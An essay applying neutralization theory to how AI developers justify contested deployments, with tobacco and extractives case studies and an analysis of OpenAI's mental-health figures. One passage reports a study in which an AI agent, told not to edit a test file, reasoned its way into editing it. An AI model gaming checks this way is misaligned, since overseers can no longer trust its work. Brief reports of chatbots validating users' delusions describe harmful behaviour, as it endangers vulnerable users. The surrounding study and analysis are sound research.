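# Techniques of neutralization in how AI developers justify contested deployments

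## Neutralization theory and its use on companies

In criminology, neutralization theory explains how people break rules they believe in. According to the theory, they find a reason why the rule does not bind them this time, such as that nobody got hurt, someone else was to blame, or a friend needed help. A neutralization is a justification or excuse that lets someone who still accepts a norm breach it without feeling or appearing guilty. The American sociologists Gresham Sykes and David Matza set out the theory in 1957 to explain juvenile delinquency. Researchers have since applied it to embezzlers, soldiers, smokers and large companies.

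Neutralization theory may also apply to AI developers because they profess norms. They publish policies on which risks they will test for and which they will not accept, and outsiders sometimes accuse them of falling short. A contested deployment is a release or use of an AI system that informed outsiders say breaches the law, a shared norm or the developer's own stated standard. The developer's response to such an accusation may be a neutralization, or it may be a good argument that sounds like one.

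### The five techniques

*Techniques of Neutralization* (Sykes and Matza, 1957) argued against a leading explanation of juvenile crime at the time, that delinquents belonged to a subculture with inverted values, in which stealing and fighting counted as right. Sykes and Matza reasoned that a boy who believed stealing was right should be indignant when arrested, yet many delinquents show guilt or shame. They often admire honest people and resent accusations that their sporting heroes broke the law. They also have maxims against stealing from friends or vandalizing a church of their own faith, which would make little sense if they saw theft and vandalism as virtues. Their families usually agree that delinquency is wrong, even when family members break the law themselves. Sykes and Matza cautioned that much of the evidence about guilt came from clinicians and from the impressions of people who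 dealt with young offenders.

That left the question of why people break laws they believe in. Sykes and Matza observed that norms are rarely absolute and instead serve as "qualified guides for action", with exceptions for time, place and person. For example, soldiers may kill enemies in combat but not after taking them prisoner. Criminal law also makes exceptions, including for self-defense, necessity, insanity and being under age. On this account, delinquents extend the exceptions further than a court or the public would allow, which lets them break a rule they still believe in. Sykes and Matza argued that delinquents often do this before the act and that it makes the act possible, but later researchers dispute this.

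They sorted the excuses into five techniques.

Denial of responsibility is the claim that other people, circumstances or an accident caused the harm. For example, a boy who steals might blame unloving parents, bad companions or a slum neighborhood, and come to see himself as a billiard ball that others have knocked into motion.

Denial of injury is the claim that an act did no real harm, or too little to matter. For example, a car thief says he only borrowed the car, or a vandal calls the damage mischief and says the owners can afford it.

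A delinquent who admits both the act and the damage can still use denial of the victim, the claim that the person harmed brought it on themselves or has no right to complain. Sykes and Matza's examples include theft from a "crooked" store owner. They also described a weaker form, in which the victim is absent, unknown or abstract, so the offender hardly thinks of anyone as harmed. This weaker form is more relevant to companies, because their products may harm people nobody in the firm will ever meet.

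Condemning the critics, which Sykes and Matza called "condemnation of the condemners", means answering an objection by attacking the motives or record of those who raise it. A delinquent says, for example, that the police are corrupt and teachers play favorites, which changes the subject from his own conduct to theirs.

The appeal to higher loyalties is the claim that a more important duty or cause justified the breach. An everyday example is a boy who refuses to inform on a friend. In the 1957 version, the loyalty was to a small group, such as a gang or a pair of siblings. Later writers broadened it to include grand causes and the general good, and the broader sense is the one that fits companies.

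Sykes and Matza were interested in how these claims deflect blame, and they did not say that the claims are false. They remarked that the delinquent's account of a bad upbringing is much like what sociologists themselves say about crime, and they set aside whether it was true. They also did not think such claims always work, since many delinquents still feel guilty.

### Later additions and moral disengagement

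The list of five was tentative, and other researchers soon lengthened it. *A Model of Neutralization Techniques* (Kaptein and van Helvoort, 2018) gathers the additions from several decades of literature. Four of them come up often when companies defend themselves.

Klockars introduced the metaphor of the ledger in 1974, in a book on a professional dealer in stolen goods. People who use it treat their conduct as an account in which good acts offset bad ones. For example, an employee who takes office supplies home might reason that years of hard work have earned them. Minor introduced the defense of necessity in 1981, the claim that there was no acceptable alternative.

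The "everyone does it" defense has several names, including the claim of normalcy. In postponement, the offender promises reform, arguing that the breach is tolerable because they regret it, are learning from it or will behave better in future. Kaptein and van Helvoort consider this a weak defense because the offender makes up for the wrong only with words.

In *From “We Didn’t Do It” to “We’ve Learned Our Lesson”*, Schoultz and Flyghed (2019) studied how three companies based wholly or partly in Sweden answered accusations of crime, and found that some of these techniques look different in a corporate setting. One of the companies was the telecoms firm Telia. When critics said that its network helped the government of Uzbekistan spy on opponents, Telia appealed to necessity, answering that it had to obey Uzbek law, which entitles the police to access the traffic. When the charge was bribery,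 a former chief executive appealed to normalcy, saying that the way Telia had bought its 3G license there was general practice. It can be hard to tell whether such a claim covers a real offense. Telia accepted responsibility for bribery in a $965 million settlement, but in 2019 a Swedish district court acquitted three of its former executives.

The psychologist Albert Bandura described much of the same behavior, which he called moral disengagement. In *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities*, Bandura (1999) argued that people's moral standards restrain them only when those standards are activated, and that people can keep them inactive in many ways. They can obscure their own part in an act, ignore or misstate its consequences, or blame and devalue the people it hurts. These three match the denials of responsibility, injury and the victim fairly closely. People can also redescribe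 the act itself. This can include moral justification, which is close to the appeal to higher loyalties, as well as euphemism and flattering comparison, which are not separate techniques among the original five.

Ethics Unwrapped's *Moral Disengagement*, a teaching page from the University of Texas, gives stock examples of euphemism and flattering comparison. Soldiers call dead civilians "collateral damage", and a manufacturer says its product kills fewer people than cigarettes do. Sykes and Matza had noticed euphemism in the car thief's "borrowing" but classified it as denial of injury. Flattering comparison is harder to spot because the comparison may be accurate even though cigarettes are a poor benchmark.

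### A model built from 1,251 examples

By the 2010s there were so many overlapping lists of neutralization techniques that a researcher could pick almost any set to study, and results were inconsistent. Kaptein and van Helvoort tried to organize the techniques into four categories, which they derived logically. Someone accused of wrongdoing can deny that the behavior was wrong or deny being responsible for it. The first requires distorting the facts or negating the norm. The second requires blaming either circumstances or something internal (their own ignorance, weakness or bad will).

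Next they searched the literature of criminology, psychology, business ethics and management for real examples and merged similar ones, which left 1,251. Each author sorted these separately. The two then compared results and refined the scheme until every category had three techniques and every technique had five subtechniques, for a total of sixty subtechniques.

| Category | Technique | Example |
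|---|---|---|
| Distorting the facts | Nuancing the facts | A smoker says nobody has really proved that cigarettes cause lung cancer |
| | Denying the facts | A tanning-bed user says the beds cannot be so bad, since many users live long |
| | Inventing new facts | A file-sharer says that free copies help musicians by making them better known |
| Negating the norm | Reducing the norm to facts | That is just how the world works |
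| | Appealing to another norm | It was for the greater good |
| | Relativizing the violation | Other people do worse |
| Blaming the circumstances | Limited options | There was no other choice |
| | Limited role | It was not my job |
| | Limited choice | The boss applied pressure, or the targets were too high |
| Hiding behind oneself | Imperfect knowledge | I did not know the gun was loaded |
| | Imperfect capabilities | I could not stop myself |
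| | Imperfect intentions | I am too lazy to walk to the recycling bin |

Most of the older techniques fit easily into the table. Denial of injury falls under denying the facts, and the appeal to higher loyalties falls under appealing to another norm. Condemning the critics counts as reducing the norm, since discrediting the accusers makes it possible to dismiss the standard they invoke. The ledger, flattering comparison and postponement all relativize the violation, while necessity belongs with limited options. Denial of responsibility is spread across the whole lower half of the table. Denial of the victim is split among three categories. Seeing victims as less than human belongs under denying the facts, saying that suckers deserve what they get under appealing to another norm, and saying that the victim was provocative under limited choice.

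Kaptein and van Helvoort say that the model covers every neutralization so far identified. They built its categories around the examples, so this coverage is a little less impressive than it sounds. Most of the examples also come from individuals, many of them violent offenders, drug users or shoppers who felt guilty. A company can plead ignorance or a lack of skill, but it can hardly plead a hot temper, so much of the fourth category does not apply to companies. The distinction between facts and norms carries over well. If a developer says that a system has harmed nobody, an outsider can look for evidence of harm. If the developer admits a harm but says that the benefits outweigh it, more evidence of the same harm will not answer the claim, and the argument has to be about whether the norm still applies. Kaptein and van Helvoort similarly recommend answering the first kind of claim with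 facts and the second with a case for the norm.

### Tobacco managers

The best-documented corporate study is of British American Tobacco (BAT). In *The Limits of Corporate Social Responsibility*, Fooks, Gilmore and colleagues (2012) examined how BAT's managers reconciled their work with what everyone by then knew about smoking, and how this affected the company's social responsibility program. They used internal company papers made public through litigation in the United States. Their searches returned 7,987 documents, many of them duplicates, and they studied more than 1,784 in detail. They checked these against a market research firm's report on twelve confidential interviews with senior head-office staff in December 1996.

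Fooks and colleagues describe three stages. In the first, managers faced falling political influence and blamed this on poor communication. The interviewees complained that critics' opinions had come to be accepted as facts. Above all, they repeated that cigarettes were a legal product. One compared smoking to dressmaking, which no country had banned either. Fooks and colleagues call this argument the defence of legality and count it among seven techniques they add to the older lists. It let the managers treat criticism as unfair without addressing its content.

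In the second stage, the corporate affairs department turned these private grievances into a shared story of persecution by emotional and extreme health campaigners. One paper dismissed a British parliamentary committee's inquiry as a "kangaroo court". The department then planned a campaign to win back influence. It surveyed politicians, officials and others, scored them on their attitude to BAT and how flexible their views were, and mapped which of them head office should manage.

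In the third stage, which was public, BAT published a corporate responsibility framework of just under 5,000 words. Fooks and colleagues found the same excuses in it, restated as positive principles. BAT described second-hand smoke as a "source of annoyance" that some health authorities considered a health concern. It said that reducing underage smoking was the job of society as a whole, and specifically of governments, educators and parents. It presented its lobbying as defending adult smokers' rights.

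BAT's managers do not seem to have seen themselves as wrongdoers. According to the interview report, staff believed that the company was already a good international citizen and had merely failed to present itself as one. This is close to what Sykes and Matza would predict. The source is unusually good because the researchers could compare what the company said in public with what its staff said among themselves.

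Twelve interviews, known through someone else's summary, are a thin basis for describing a whole management. Fooks and colleagues also classified some ordinary sentences as neutralizations. When BAT wrote that governments should make balanced decisions based on sound evidence, they coded it as condemning the critics. That reading is persuasive because the medical evidence on smoking is settled and the internal papers are available. But a firm with an honest scientific disagreement could publish the same sentence, and an outsider without the internal papers would struggle to tell the difference.

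### Replies to human-rights accusations

Tobacco might be a special case, since no ordinary product kills so many of the people who use it as intended. In *Extracting Legitimacy*, Maher, Neumann and Slot Lykke (2021) studied a different industry, extractives (oil, gas and mining), using only public statements. They took 162 replies that ten firms gave over 14 years to accusations of human-rights abuse, as recorded by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, which tracks such accusations. They coded each reply under one or more of six types of answer, four from a 1989 scheme and two added because they kept turning up in the replies.

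| Type of reply | What the firm does | Replies | Share of 162 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-promotion | Advertises its own merits | 118 | 73% |
| Justification | Accepts responsibility but rejects the accusers' standard | 71 | 44% |
| Evasion | Declines to engage with the accusation | 69 | 43% |
| Denial | Says the event did not happen, or that the firm did not cause it | 67 | 41% |
| Excuse | Says it had limited control over the event | 49 | 30% |
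| Concession | Accepts the event, the responsibility and the standard | 45 | 28% |

The counts add up to 419, or about 2.6 types per reply, so the typical firm used more than one type of defense. Self-promotion was by far the most common. It works like the ledger when a firm lists its good deeds instead of answering the accusation.

Of the 71 justifications, 51 appealed to legal rights. This was also the tobacco managers' favorite defense, and finding it again in another industry, under another coding scheme, makes it less likely to be peculiar to BAT. Companies appealed to higher loyalties in 18 replies, accused their accusers of malicious intentions in 15, and said in 12 that acting otherwise would have led to something worse. They argued in only five that other companies did the same.

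These findings don't show how many of the firms had done wrong, because an innocent firm will also deny a false accusation, cite the law and mention its record. Evasion may be more informative, since a firm with a good answer has some reason to give it. Maher, Neumann and Slot Lykke found that firms avoided the debate in some way in 43% of the replies, though a firm may also keep quiet on its lawyers' advice.

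### What it means for a company to neutralize

In the original theory, delinquents neutralize to protect their self-image. A company has no conscience, and several people usually draft its statements, lawyers check them, and the person who signs may not believe every word. Schoultz and Flyghed therefore treat corporate accounts as organizational devices for avoiding blame, and consider the psychology of any one speaker less relevant. Fooks and colleagues add that while delinquents try to fit their acts to society's norms, mostly in their own heads and among friends, a large company can also use its reach and money to move the norms toward what it already does.

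Some excuses are available only to organizations. Schoultz and Flyghed drew up a list of 25 neutralizations, based on earlier research and on more than 300 company publications and over 500 news items on their three firms, and it includes several of this kind. A firm can spread responsibility over the board, the chief executive and the legal department until nobody holds it. It can blame a manager who has left. It can say that the offense happened in a former era and that the company has changed, or gain trust by announcing a partnership with a respected charity. Once the public accepts an account of this kind, other companies can use it as well.

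A company's justifications can also matter to its employees. Some British American Tobacco staff wanted the company to improve its image partly because, outside work, they met the friends and families of smokers who had died. An official justification gave them something to say. A company neutralizes when it gives a reason that lets it breach a norm it still professes without appearing guilty. That reason may also let employees take part without feeling guilty. Outsiders can use documents to check the norm, the conduct that seems to breach it, and the reason the company gives, but it is much harder for them to find out what employees feel.

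Sykes and Matza wanted to explain how people break norms they profess, so their puzzle does not arise if a company says openly that a rule is wrong and that it will not follow it. Schoultz and Flyghed include such statements in their list as "moral indifference", but the statements fit the original theory badly.

AI developers give their reasons in several kinds of document, each written for different readers. A launch post announces a new system to customers and the press, so praise is expected and proves little. A system card, published with a model, reports its tests, risks and safeguards. It is more technical, and it often has to explain why a worrying result did not stop the release. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The developer normally writes it before the release in question, so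 readers can compare later statements with the norm the developer professed. In court filings, lawyers argue for one side and may plead several defenses at once, so a filing shows what the company is willing to argue, not necessarily what its managers thought when they decided. Litigation can also make internal messages public, as it did with tobacco. Executives' remarks in interviews, on social media or before legislators are the least polished of these sources. They can be more candid than reviewed text, but they can also be careless, and one remark is weak evidence of what a company decided or why.

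## How a neutralization differs from a good reason

A neutralization can also be a good reason. A father who runs a red light to get a badly injured child to hospital breaks a rule he accepts, and the emergency stops him from feeling or looking guilty. His reason fits the definition of a neutralization, yet most people would agree with it. So fitting one of the techniques doesn't settle whether a developer's statement is a good reason. To judge that, an outsider needs to ask whether the statement is true, whether the speaker believes it, and whether it influenced the decision.

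### Truth, belief and influence

Critics often confuse these questions. They show that managers had decided before a test result came back and conclude that the company's safety claim is false, or they show that the claim is false and conclude that the company lied. Neither conclusion follows, as some invented cases illustrate.

| Case | Is the claim true? | Does the speaker believe it? | Did it influence the decision? |
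|---|---|---|---|
| Managers wait for a safety test, get a good result and release the model because of it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A faulty test misses a serious flaw, and managers release the model because they trust the result | No | Yes | Yes |
| Managers fix a launch date, later get a good result, and give it as their reason | Yes | Yes | No |
| Managers who have already decided persuade themselves that a known flaw is harmless | No | Yes | No |
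| A press officer who thinks the model is unsafe calls it safe, and happens to be right | Yes | No | No |

The faulty test led to an honest mistake, and the remedy is a better test. The managers who set the date first made a true claim about the model, but they were misleading about how they made their decision. A customer deciding whether to use this model mainly needs to know whether the claim is true, but anyone deciding whether to trust the company about its next model needs to know whether evidence affects what the company does.

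Influence here means that the decision depended on the evidence. Risk reasoning is an assessment of harm and benefit that could have changed the decision. A rationalization is a reason devised to fit a decision already made, and the developer would have given it whatever the evidence showed.

An excuse can also affect a decision without anyone weighing the evidence. Managers might go ahead with a release only because they have something presentable to say about it, and lose their nerve otherwise. Sykes and Matza thought neutralizations work roughly this way. Such an excuse helps cause the release, but it is still a rationalization if the managers would have made the same excuse and gone ahead even with worse evidence.

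### Two developers and one sentence

Suppose developers A and B have built identical models. Both run the same test of whether their model would help a novice make a dangerous pathogen, and both get a reassuring result. They release their models and publish the sentence "the benefits outweigh the risks". If the result had been bad, A would have canceled the launch, but B would have launched anyway and published the same sentence, perhaps adding that the information was already online.

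Because the models are identical, the sentence is either true of both or false of both, and B's model is no more dangerous to the public than A's. Managers at both companies may also sincerely believe the sentence, so nobody could tell A from B by studying it.

The difference shows up over many releases. Suppose each developer builds 100 models, 10 of which are too dangerous to release, and the test catches 8 of those 10 and never raises a false alarm. A cancels the 8 models it catches and releases 92, of which 2 (about 2%) are dangerous. B releases all 100, of which 10 (10%) are dangerous. Listeners learn something when A says that the benefits outweigh the risks, because A would not have said it about most of the dangerous models, but they learn nothing when B says it, because B says it about every model.

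Most real developers probably fall somewhere between A and B. A company might cancel a launch over a catastrophic result but not over a moderately bad one, so it is useful to ask how bad the evidence would have had to be to stop the launch. Ignoring a particular test can also be reasonable. A company that makes spam filters has good grounds for thinking its product cannot help anyone make a pathogen, so it need not plan its launch around a test for that.

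A's motives could also be less admirable than they look. Perhaps it would have canceled only because it feared lawsuits. Its decision would still have depended on the evidence, and that may be enough for an overseer. An overseer here is anyone who took no part in the decision and whose job is to check the developer, such as a regulator, auditor, board member, court or journalist.

It is harder to say what a company "would have done" when its managers disagree. The head of safety might have wanted to cancel the launch, and the chief executive might have refused. The answer then depends on who had the power to stop the launch and what evidence would have persuaded that person to do so.

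### Which norm did the developer breach?

People can rationalize decisions that break no rule, such as buying an expensive car. Neutralization theory applies only if the actor accepts a norm and has breached it. Sykes and Matza contrasted delinquents with wartime conscientious objectors, who thought they were in the right. *The Techniques of Neutralization and Violence* (Agnew, 1994) found the kind of attitudes the theory requires in a survey of American adolescents. Only a small percentage approved of violence in general, but a large percentage accepted justifications for it in particular situations.

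The norm in AI is often unclear. Informed people disagree about how much testing a model needs before release, whether developers may train on copyrighted work without permission, and whether they should publish a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run and modify it. A developer that publishes weights because it thinks openness makes AI safer is more like the conscientious objector than the delinquent. It may be wrong, but it is not making excuses for breaking a norm it accepts. If critics could choose the norm, they could make anyone who disagreed with them look guilty.

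A reasonable approach is to look for the norm first in the developer's own commitments, then in the law, and then in wide public agreement. These sources are ordered by how well they show that the developer accepts the norm, not by importance, since a legal duty overrides a company policy.

Suppose a developer promises in its safety framework to finish certain tests before any release, then releases a model with the tests unfinished and explains that a competitor was about to launch. The explanation is a clear candidate for a neutralization, because the developer wrote the norm itself and outsiders can check the breach. But many commitments are much vaguer, and judging developers only by their own promises would also reward those that promise nothing.

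The law helps with that second problem. Few companies claim to be free to break the law, so an overseer can presume that a developer accepts it unless the developer says otherwise. But courts have not settled how some older laws apply to AI. A developer that argues in good faith that its conduct is legal is denying that it broke the law, and it would be premature to call that argument an excuse while the legal question is open.

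An overseer hardly needs a document to establish some norms, such as the norm against lying to customers about a known danger. Public agreement has to be specific as well as wide. Nearly everyone agrees that AI should be safe, but they may not agree that safety requires an outside audit. Public agreement is also the weakest evidence that a developer accepts a norm, because a poll can show what the public thinks without showing what the developer thinks. If an overseer finds no norm in any of these places, the developer and its critics disagree, and they should argue about the merits.

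### Does the excuse come before the act?

Sykes and Matza hypothesized that the excuse comes before the act and makes it possible. This claim about timing has been the most disputed part of their theory. Most of the evidence comes from asking people about their offenses afterwards, when an accurate memory of their reasoning may sound the same as a story they made up later. According to Kaptein and van Helvoort, Sykes and Matza preferred "neutralization" for a justification given before the act and "rationalization" for one given after it, but later writers increasingly treat the two as synonyms.

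Maruna and Copes (2005) reviewed the field in *What Have We Learned From Five Decades of Neutralization Research?* and called the theory "badly underdeveloped". They found mixed support for it, partly because researchers had treated it as a theory of why people start offending. They thought this made little sense, since people can hardly neutralize something they have not yet done. In their view, neutralizations help explain why people continue to offend or stop. They also rejected the assumptions that all excuses are bad and that offenders reform only by accepting complete responsibility.

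Their point about timing seems hasty, because people can prepare an excuse for something they plan to do. A driver who is late for work may decide that the speed limit is too low before speeding. But their view fits companies that release one model after another, since an excuse written after one release is available before the next.

Longitudinal studies, which question the same people several times, can test the order better than one-off interviews. Some measure moral disengagement, Bandura's closely related concept. Ribeaud and Eisner (2010), in *Are Moral Disengagement, Neutralization Techniques, and Self-Serving Cognitive Distortions the Same?*, built a single scale for the overlapping concepts and tested it on a large sample of preadolescents. Their work gives some reason to count studies of moral disengagement as evidence alongside studies of neutralization.

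The results conflict. In *Causal Model of Neutralization Acceptance and Delinquency*, Topalli, Higgins and Copes (2014) used data on young people aged 12 to 16 from the evaluation of an American gang-prevention program. The young people fell into four stable groups, and those who accepted more neutralizations were more delinquent. A statistical model indicated that neutralizing led to delinquency, as Sykes and Matza had proposed. Heith Copes had co-written the skeptical review nine years earlier.

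In the same year, *Rationalizing Delinquency* (Rebellon, Manasse and colleagues, 2014) reported nearly the opposite from a study of 626 young people in New Hampshire. Attitudes and behavior affected each other, but the effect of behavior on attitudes was much stronger. The study measured attitudes toward delinquency, a broader category than neutralizations, so the two studies may contradict each other less sharply than they seem to.

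Ribeaud and Eisner (2015), in *The Nature of the Association Between Moral Neutralization and Aggression*, surveyed the same 1,032 children at average ages of 11.4 and 13.7. Neutralizing at the earlier age had almost no effect on later aggression once they accounted for earlier aggression, and aggression had almost no effect on later neutralizing. At any one time, though, the two were closely linked, with effects of the same size in each direction. The surveys were more than two years apart, so they would miss any effect of an excuse that lasted only an afternoon or a month.

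Other researchers found that the influence runs both ways. *Moral Emotions and Moral Disengagement*, which surveyed participants four times, found that aggression and moral disengagement each increased the other over time. *Delinquent Peers, Beliefs, and Delinquent Behavior*, which used three rounds of a survey in Rochester, New York, concluded that simple one-way explanations were inadequate.

An act and its justification may also have a common cause. Romera, Ortega-Ruiz and colleagues (2021), in *Bullying Perpetration, Moral Disengagement and Need for Popularity*, surveyed 3,017 Spanish adolescents four times, six months apart. When they compared adolescents with one another, those who were more morally disengaged went on to bully more. But when they compared each adolescent with his or her own usual level, it was a stronger wish to be popular that predicted both more disengagement and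 more bullying. A commercial motive could work similarly in a company, producing the release and its justification at about the same time.

None of this settles whether the justification comes before or after the act, and the evidence comes from adolescents answering questionnaires. Romera and colleagues, for instance, asked them whether they agreed that teasing someone does not really hurt that person. Answering such a question is very different from deciding, as a board, whether to release a model. Companies do leave better records than adolescents, because their drafts, minutes and messages are dated.

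Some AI agents write out their reasoning before they act, which makes them an unusual source of evidence here. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave agents coding tasks in which one test contradicted the written specification, and told them not to edit the test file. In one episode, the model Qwen3.7-Plus reasoned that fixing the test was "the pragmatic choice" and that any reasonable human auditor would understand, then edited the file. Ozer and Nti found such excerpts by searching the transcripts, so they show that a justification can accompany the choice itself, but not how often it does. The excerpts are not evidence about the managers of AI companies.

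In judging a developer, whether the justification came before or after the act matters less than whether the evidence could have changed the decision. Companies usually write the launch post before the launch, so even a rationalization nearly always precedes the act. A system card written in the last days before a release may still accurately report a decision that managers made weeks earlier on good evidence.

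### Objections

Developer B's sentence is exactly as true as developer A's. Calling it false because B would have published it anyway would be an example of what philosophers call the genetic fallacy, which is rejecting a claim because of where it came from. An overseer who can check the claim directly should therefore do so and ignore its origin. Often the overseer cannot, because the developer has the model, the test data and most of the experts. The overseer then has to rely on the developer's word, and how the developer arrived at the claim affects how far to trust it, since a developer that would have said the same thing whether or not it was true has given no evidence for it.

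A more serious worry is that the label fits any defense. If a company says that no harm occurred, a critic can call it denial of injury. If the company admits the harm and gives a reason, the critic can call it an appeal to higher loyalties or to necessity, and if it apologizes and promises to improve, the critic can call it postponement. With sixty subtechniques to choose from, a determined critic will always find one. Ljubicic (2018), in *Who Assuages Feelings of Guilt*, reports a related objection to the original theory from the criminologist Agnew, that some of the techniques are very difficult to measure, which makes the theory hard to test.

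Kaptein and van Helvoort tested whether other people could apply their scheme. They gave nine academics and practitioners 30 randomly chosen examples, and the answers matched their original classification in 93% of cases for the technique and 85% for the subtechnique. This is good agreement for such a long list. But they had already classified every example as a neutralization, so the test shows that people can agree on which label fits, not whether they can tell a neutralization from an honest defense.

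The objection succeeds against anyone who thinks the label alone settles the matter. It is much weaker against the claim that a developer would have gone ahead whatever the evidence showed, because facts can refute that claim. The claim fails if the developer has delayed or canceled similar releases after bad results, or if internal records show that the person in charge was ready to stop this one. A charge of neutralization also fails if the developer never accepted the norm or did not breach it. Critics should say in advance which of these findings would make them withdraw the charge. Sometimes the records will be private and nobody outside the developer will be able to tell, and critics should then say that they do not know.

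The theory can also be tested. Kaptein and van Helvoort expect people to prefer excuses that leave other excuses available. Someone who disputes the facts can later dispute the norm, and then blame circumstances, but the reverse is hard. If accused companies did not tend to change their defenses in this order, that would count against the model. But a company that did follow this order might just be learning the facts over time.

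A company's court filings may not reflect what anyone there thinks. A defendant can plead that its product did no harm and also that, if it did, the user was to blame, even if nobody at the company believes both. The pleading is even weaker evidence of why managers released the product months or years earlier. The plaintiff's complaint is just as partisan and may quote internal messages selectively.

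A legal filing can contain a neutralization regardless of what the managers privately think. An overseer can compare the filing with the developer's own safety framework, which may assign the developer a responsibility that its lawyers now assign to the user. The argument is harder to attribute to legal tactics if executives also make it in interviews or launch posts, where no court rule or deadline required them to respond. Sworn testimony and internal documents that emerge in the case are usually better evidence than the pleadings, particularly if they date from before the decision to deploy.

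## Denial of injury and claims that harm is rare

An AI developer denies injury when it claims that its product did no real harm, or too little to matter. It is likely to word this claim more carefully than Sykes and Matza's vandal did. It may say that harm is rare, that nobody has proved it, that the benefit to most users outweighs it, or that it happens only in artificial tests. Any of these can be accurate, so it helps to know which valid finding each one resembles.

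| Form | What a developer might say | The legitimate finding it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| Harm is rare | Only a tiny share of conversations go wrong | A measured rate, with its margin of error, that is low for a harm of that severity |
| Harm is unproven | Nobody has shown that our product causes this | Studies that would probably have found the harm looked for it and did not find it |
| Average benefit | Our product helps hundreds of millions of people | A comparison of measured benefits and harms, including who bears the harms and what it would cost to avoid them |
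| Harm is hypothetical | This happens only in contrived tests | Records of real use in which the tested situation hardly ever comes up |

The claim that a release adds little to the risk already posed by competitors' models is separate from denial of injury, because it can be true even of a very harmful product.

### OpenAI's estimates of October 2025

A much-discussed example of the first form is OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). OpenAI published it two months after the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager, sued the company over his suicide. It called conversations that raise safety concerns, such as those involving psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking, "extremely rare" and estimated how often they occur.

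| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | People a week, at 800 million users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible emergency related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% (including implicit signs) |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

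Others calculated the number of people from the percentages OpenAI published and ChatGPT's user base, which was about 800 million a week at the time. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* gave the totals for psychosis and suicide. Some users show more than one sign, so adding the rows together would count them twice.

The rate and the absolute number are both correct. The rate describes how common such conversations are among users, while a health service or regulator can use the number to gauge the size of the problem. Jason Nagata, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco, said in Arise News' *OpenAI reveals 0.07% of ChatGPT users show signs of psychosis* that 0.07% sounds small but is "quite significant" at population scale. "Extremely rare" is also a generous description, since 0.15% would count as "uncommon" and 0.07%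 as "rare" on the scale that European medicine leaflets use for side effects.

But the figure of 1.2 million does not show how many people ChatGPT harmed, because signs of distress need not be side effects of using it. People who are already suicidal may tell a chatbot about it, as they might tell a friend, and some of them may be better off for it. Even a chatbot that did only good would have a great many such conversations if it were popular. To find out how many people ChatGPT harmed, researchers would have to compare users with similar people who did not use it, or at least look at how ChatGPT replied.

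OpenAI also explained why its estimates are uncertain. When a condition is rare, even a good detector may produce more false alarms than correct detections. Suppose 700 of every million users show signs of psychosis or mania, and a detector finds 630 of them but wrongly flags one in a thousand of the other users, or about 1,000 people. The developer would report a rate of 0.16%, more than double the true one. A detector that misses many cases would make the rate look too low. OpenAI did not give its detector's error rates in the post, but it warned that the estimates might change materially.

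OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 had cut failing responses in real use by 65% for both psychosis and mania and suicide and self-harm, and by about 80% for emotional reliance. It counted a response as failing if the response did not fully comply with OpenAI's own guidelines. Psychiatrists and psychologists who compared more than 1,800 responses found that the updated model gave 39% to 52% fewer undesired responses than GPT-4o, an older model. They agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time, so experts often differ on what counts as a bad response.

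These are relative reductions, and OpenAI did not say how often responses still fail in real use. A 65% cut could mean a fall from 20% to 7%, or from 2% to 0.7%. If each of the 1.2 million people had one exchange that could go wrong, a 7% failure rate would leave 84,000 failures a week and a 0.7% rate would leave 8,400. The remaining failure rate would be a better measure of harm from the product than the number of users in distress.

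OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the share of acceptable responses on a new test of conversations with signs of delusions, psychosis or mania rose from 27% before the update to 93% after it. OpenAI built the test around cases that its models handled badly, so the 27% does not mean that the older model failed most distressed users, and the improvement on typical conversations may be smaller. The test did not exist when OpenAI launched the older version in August, so a lack of bad results on delusions at that point would have meant little.

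OpenAI's wording fits denial of injury, but its conduct mostly does not. Someone who uses rarity as an excuse normally does so to justify changing nothing. OpenAI volunteered the figures that critics then used against it, changed the model, and added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard tests for future releases.

### Evidence from 2026

By September 2026 more than one billion people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). If the percentages had stayed the same, at least 1.5 million people a week would have shown signs of suicidal planning and at least 700,000 would have shown signs of psychosis or mania, though the percentages may well have changed. In *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), OpenAI again described such cases as rare but gave no new estimate.

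Independent testing supports the claim that chatbots have improved. In August 2026 the research organization Transluce published results from more than 50,000 simulated conversations between users in crisis and 77 versions of AI models from several companies. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o and two other older models. Many of the simulated users were designed to be difficult cases, so these rates do not describe ordinary use. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots on real transcripts from 18 people who reported delusional spirals, and found that current models still show the behaviors associated with such spirals.

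*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. It found severe potential to distort the user's view of reality in 0.076% of them, for example because Claude confirmed a delusional belief. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, the researchers estimated 76,000 of the first kind and 300,000 of the second each day.

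They also looked for signs that the distortion had actually happened, such as a user acting on a false belief, and found them in 0.048% of conversations. They called this a likely lower bound, since people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never report it. A developer can evidently report a low rate along with the absolute number and the cases it probably missed, although that may be easier in a research paper than in a launch post.

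### Unproven harm

As of 2026, nobody appears to have established how often chatbots cause or worsen mental illness. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 185 reports from people who said that a chatbot had harmed their own or someone else's mental health. Clinicians judged that 102 described delusions, and in 50 of these the chatbot had validated the beliefs. Four reports described a death by suicide. Because the people had chosen to report harm and nobody verified their accounts, Morrin and colleagues warned that the study does not show how common such harm is or that chatbots caused it.

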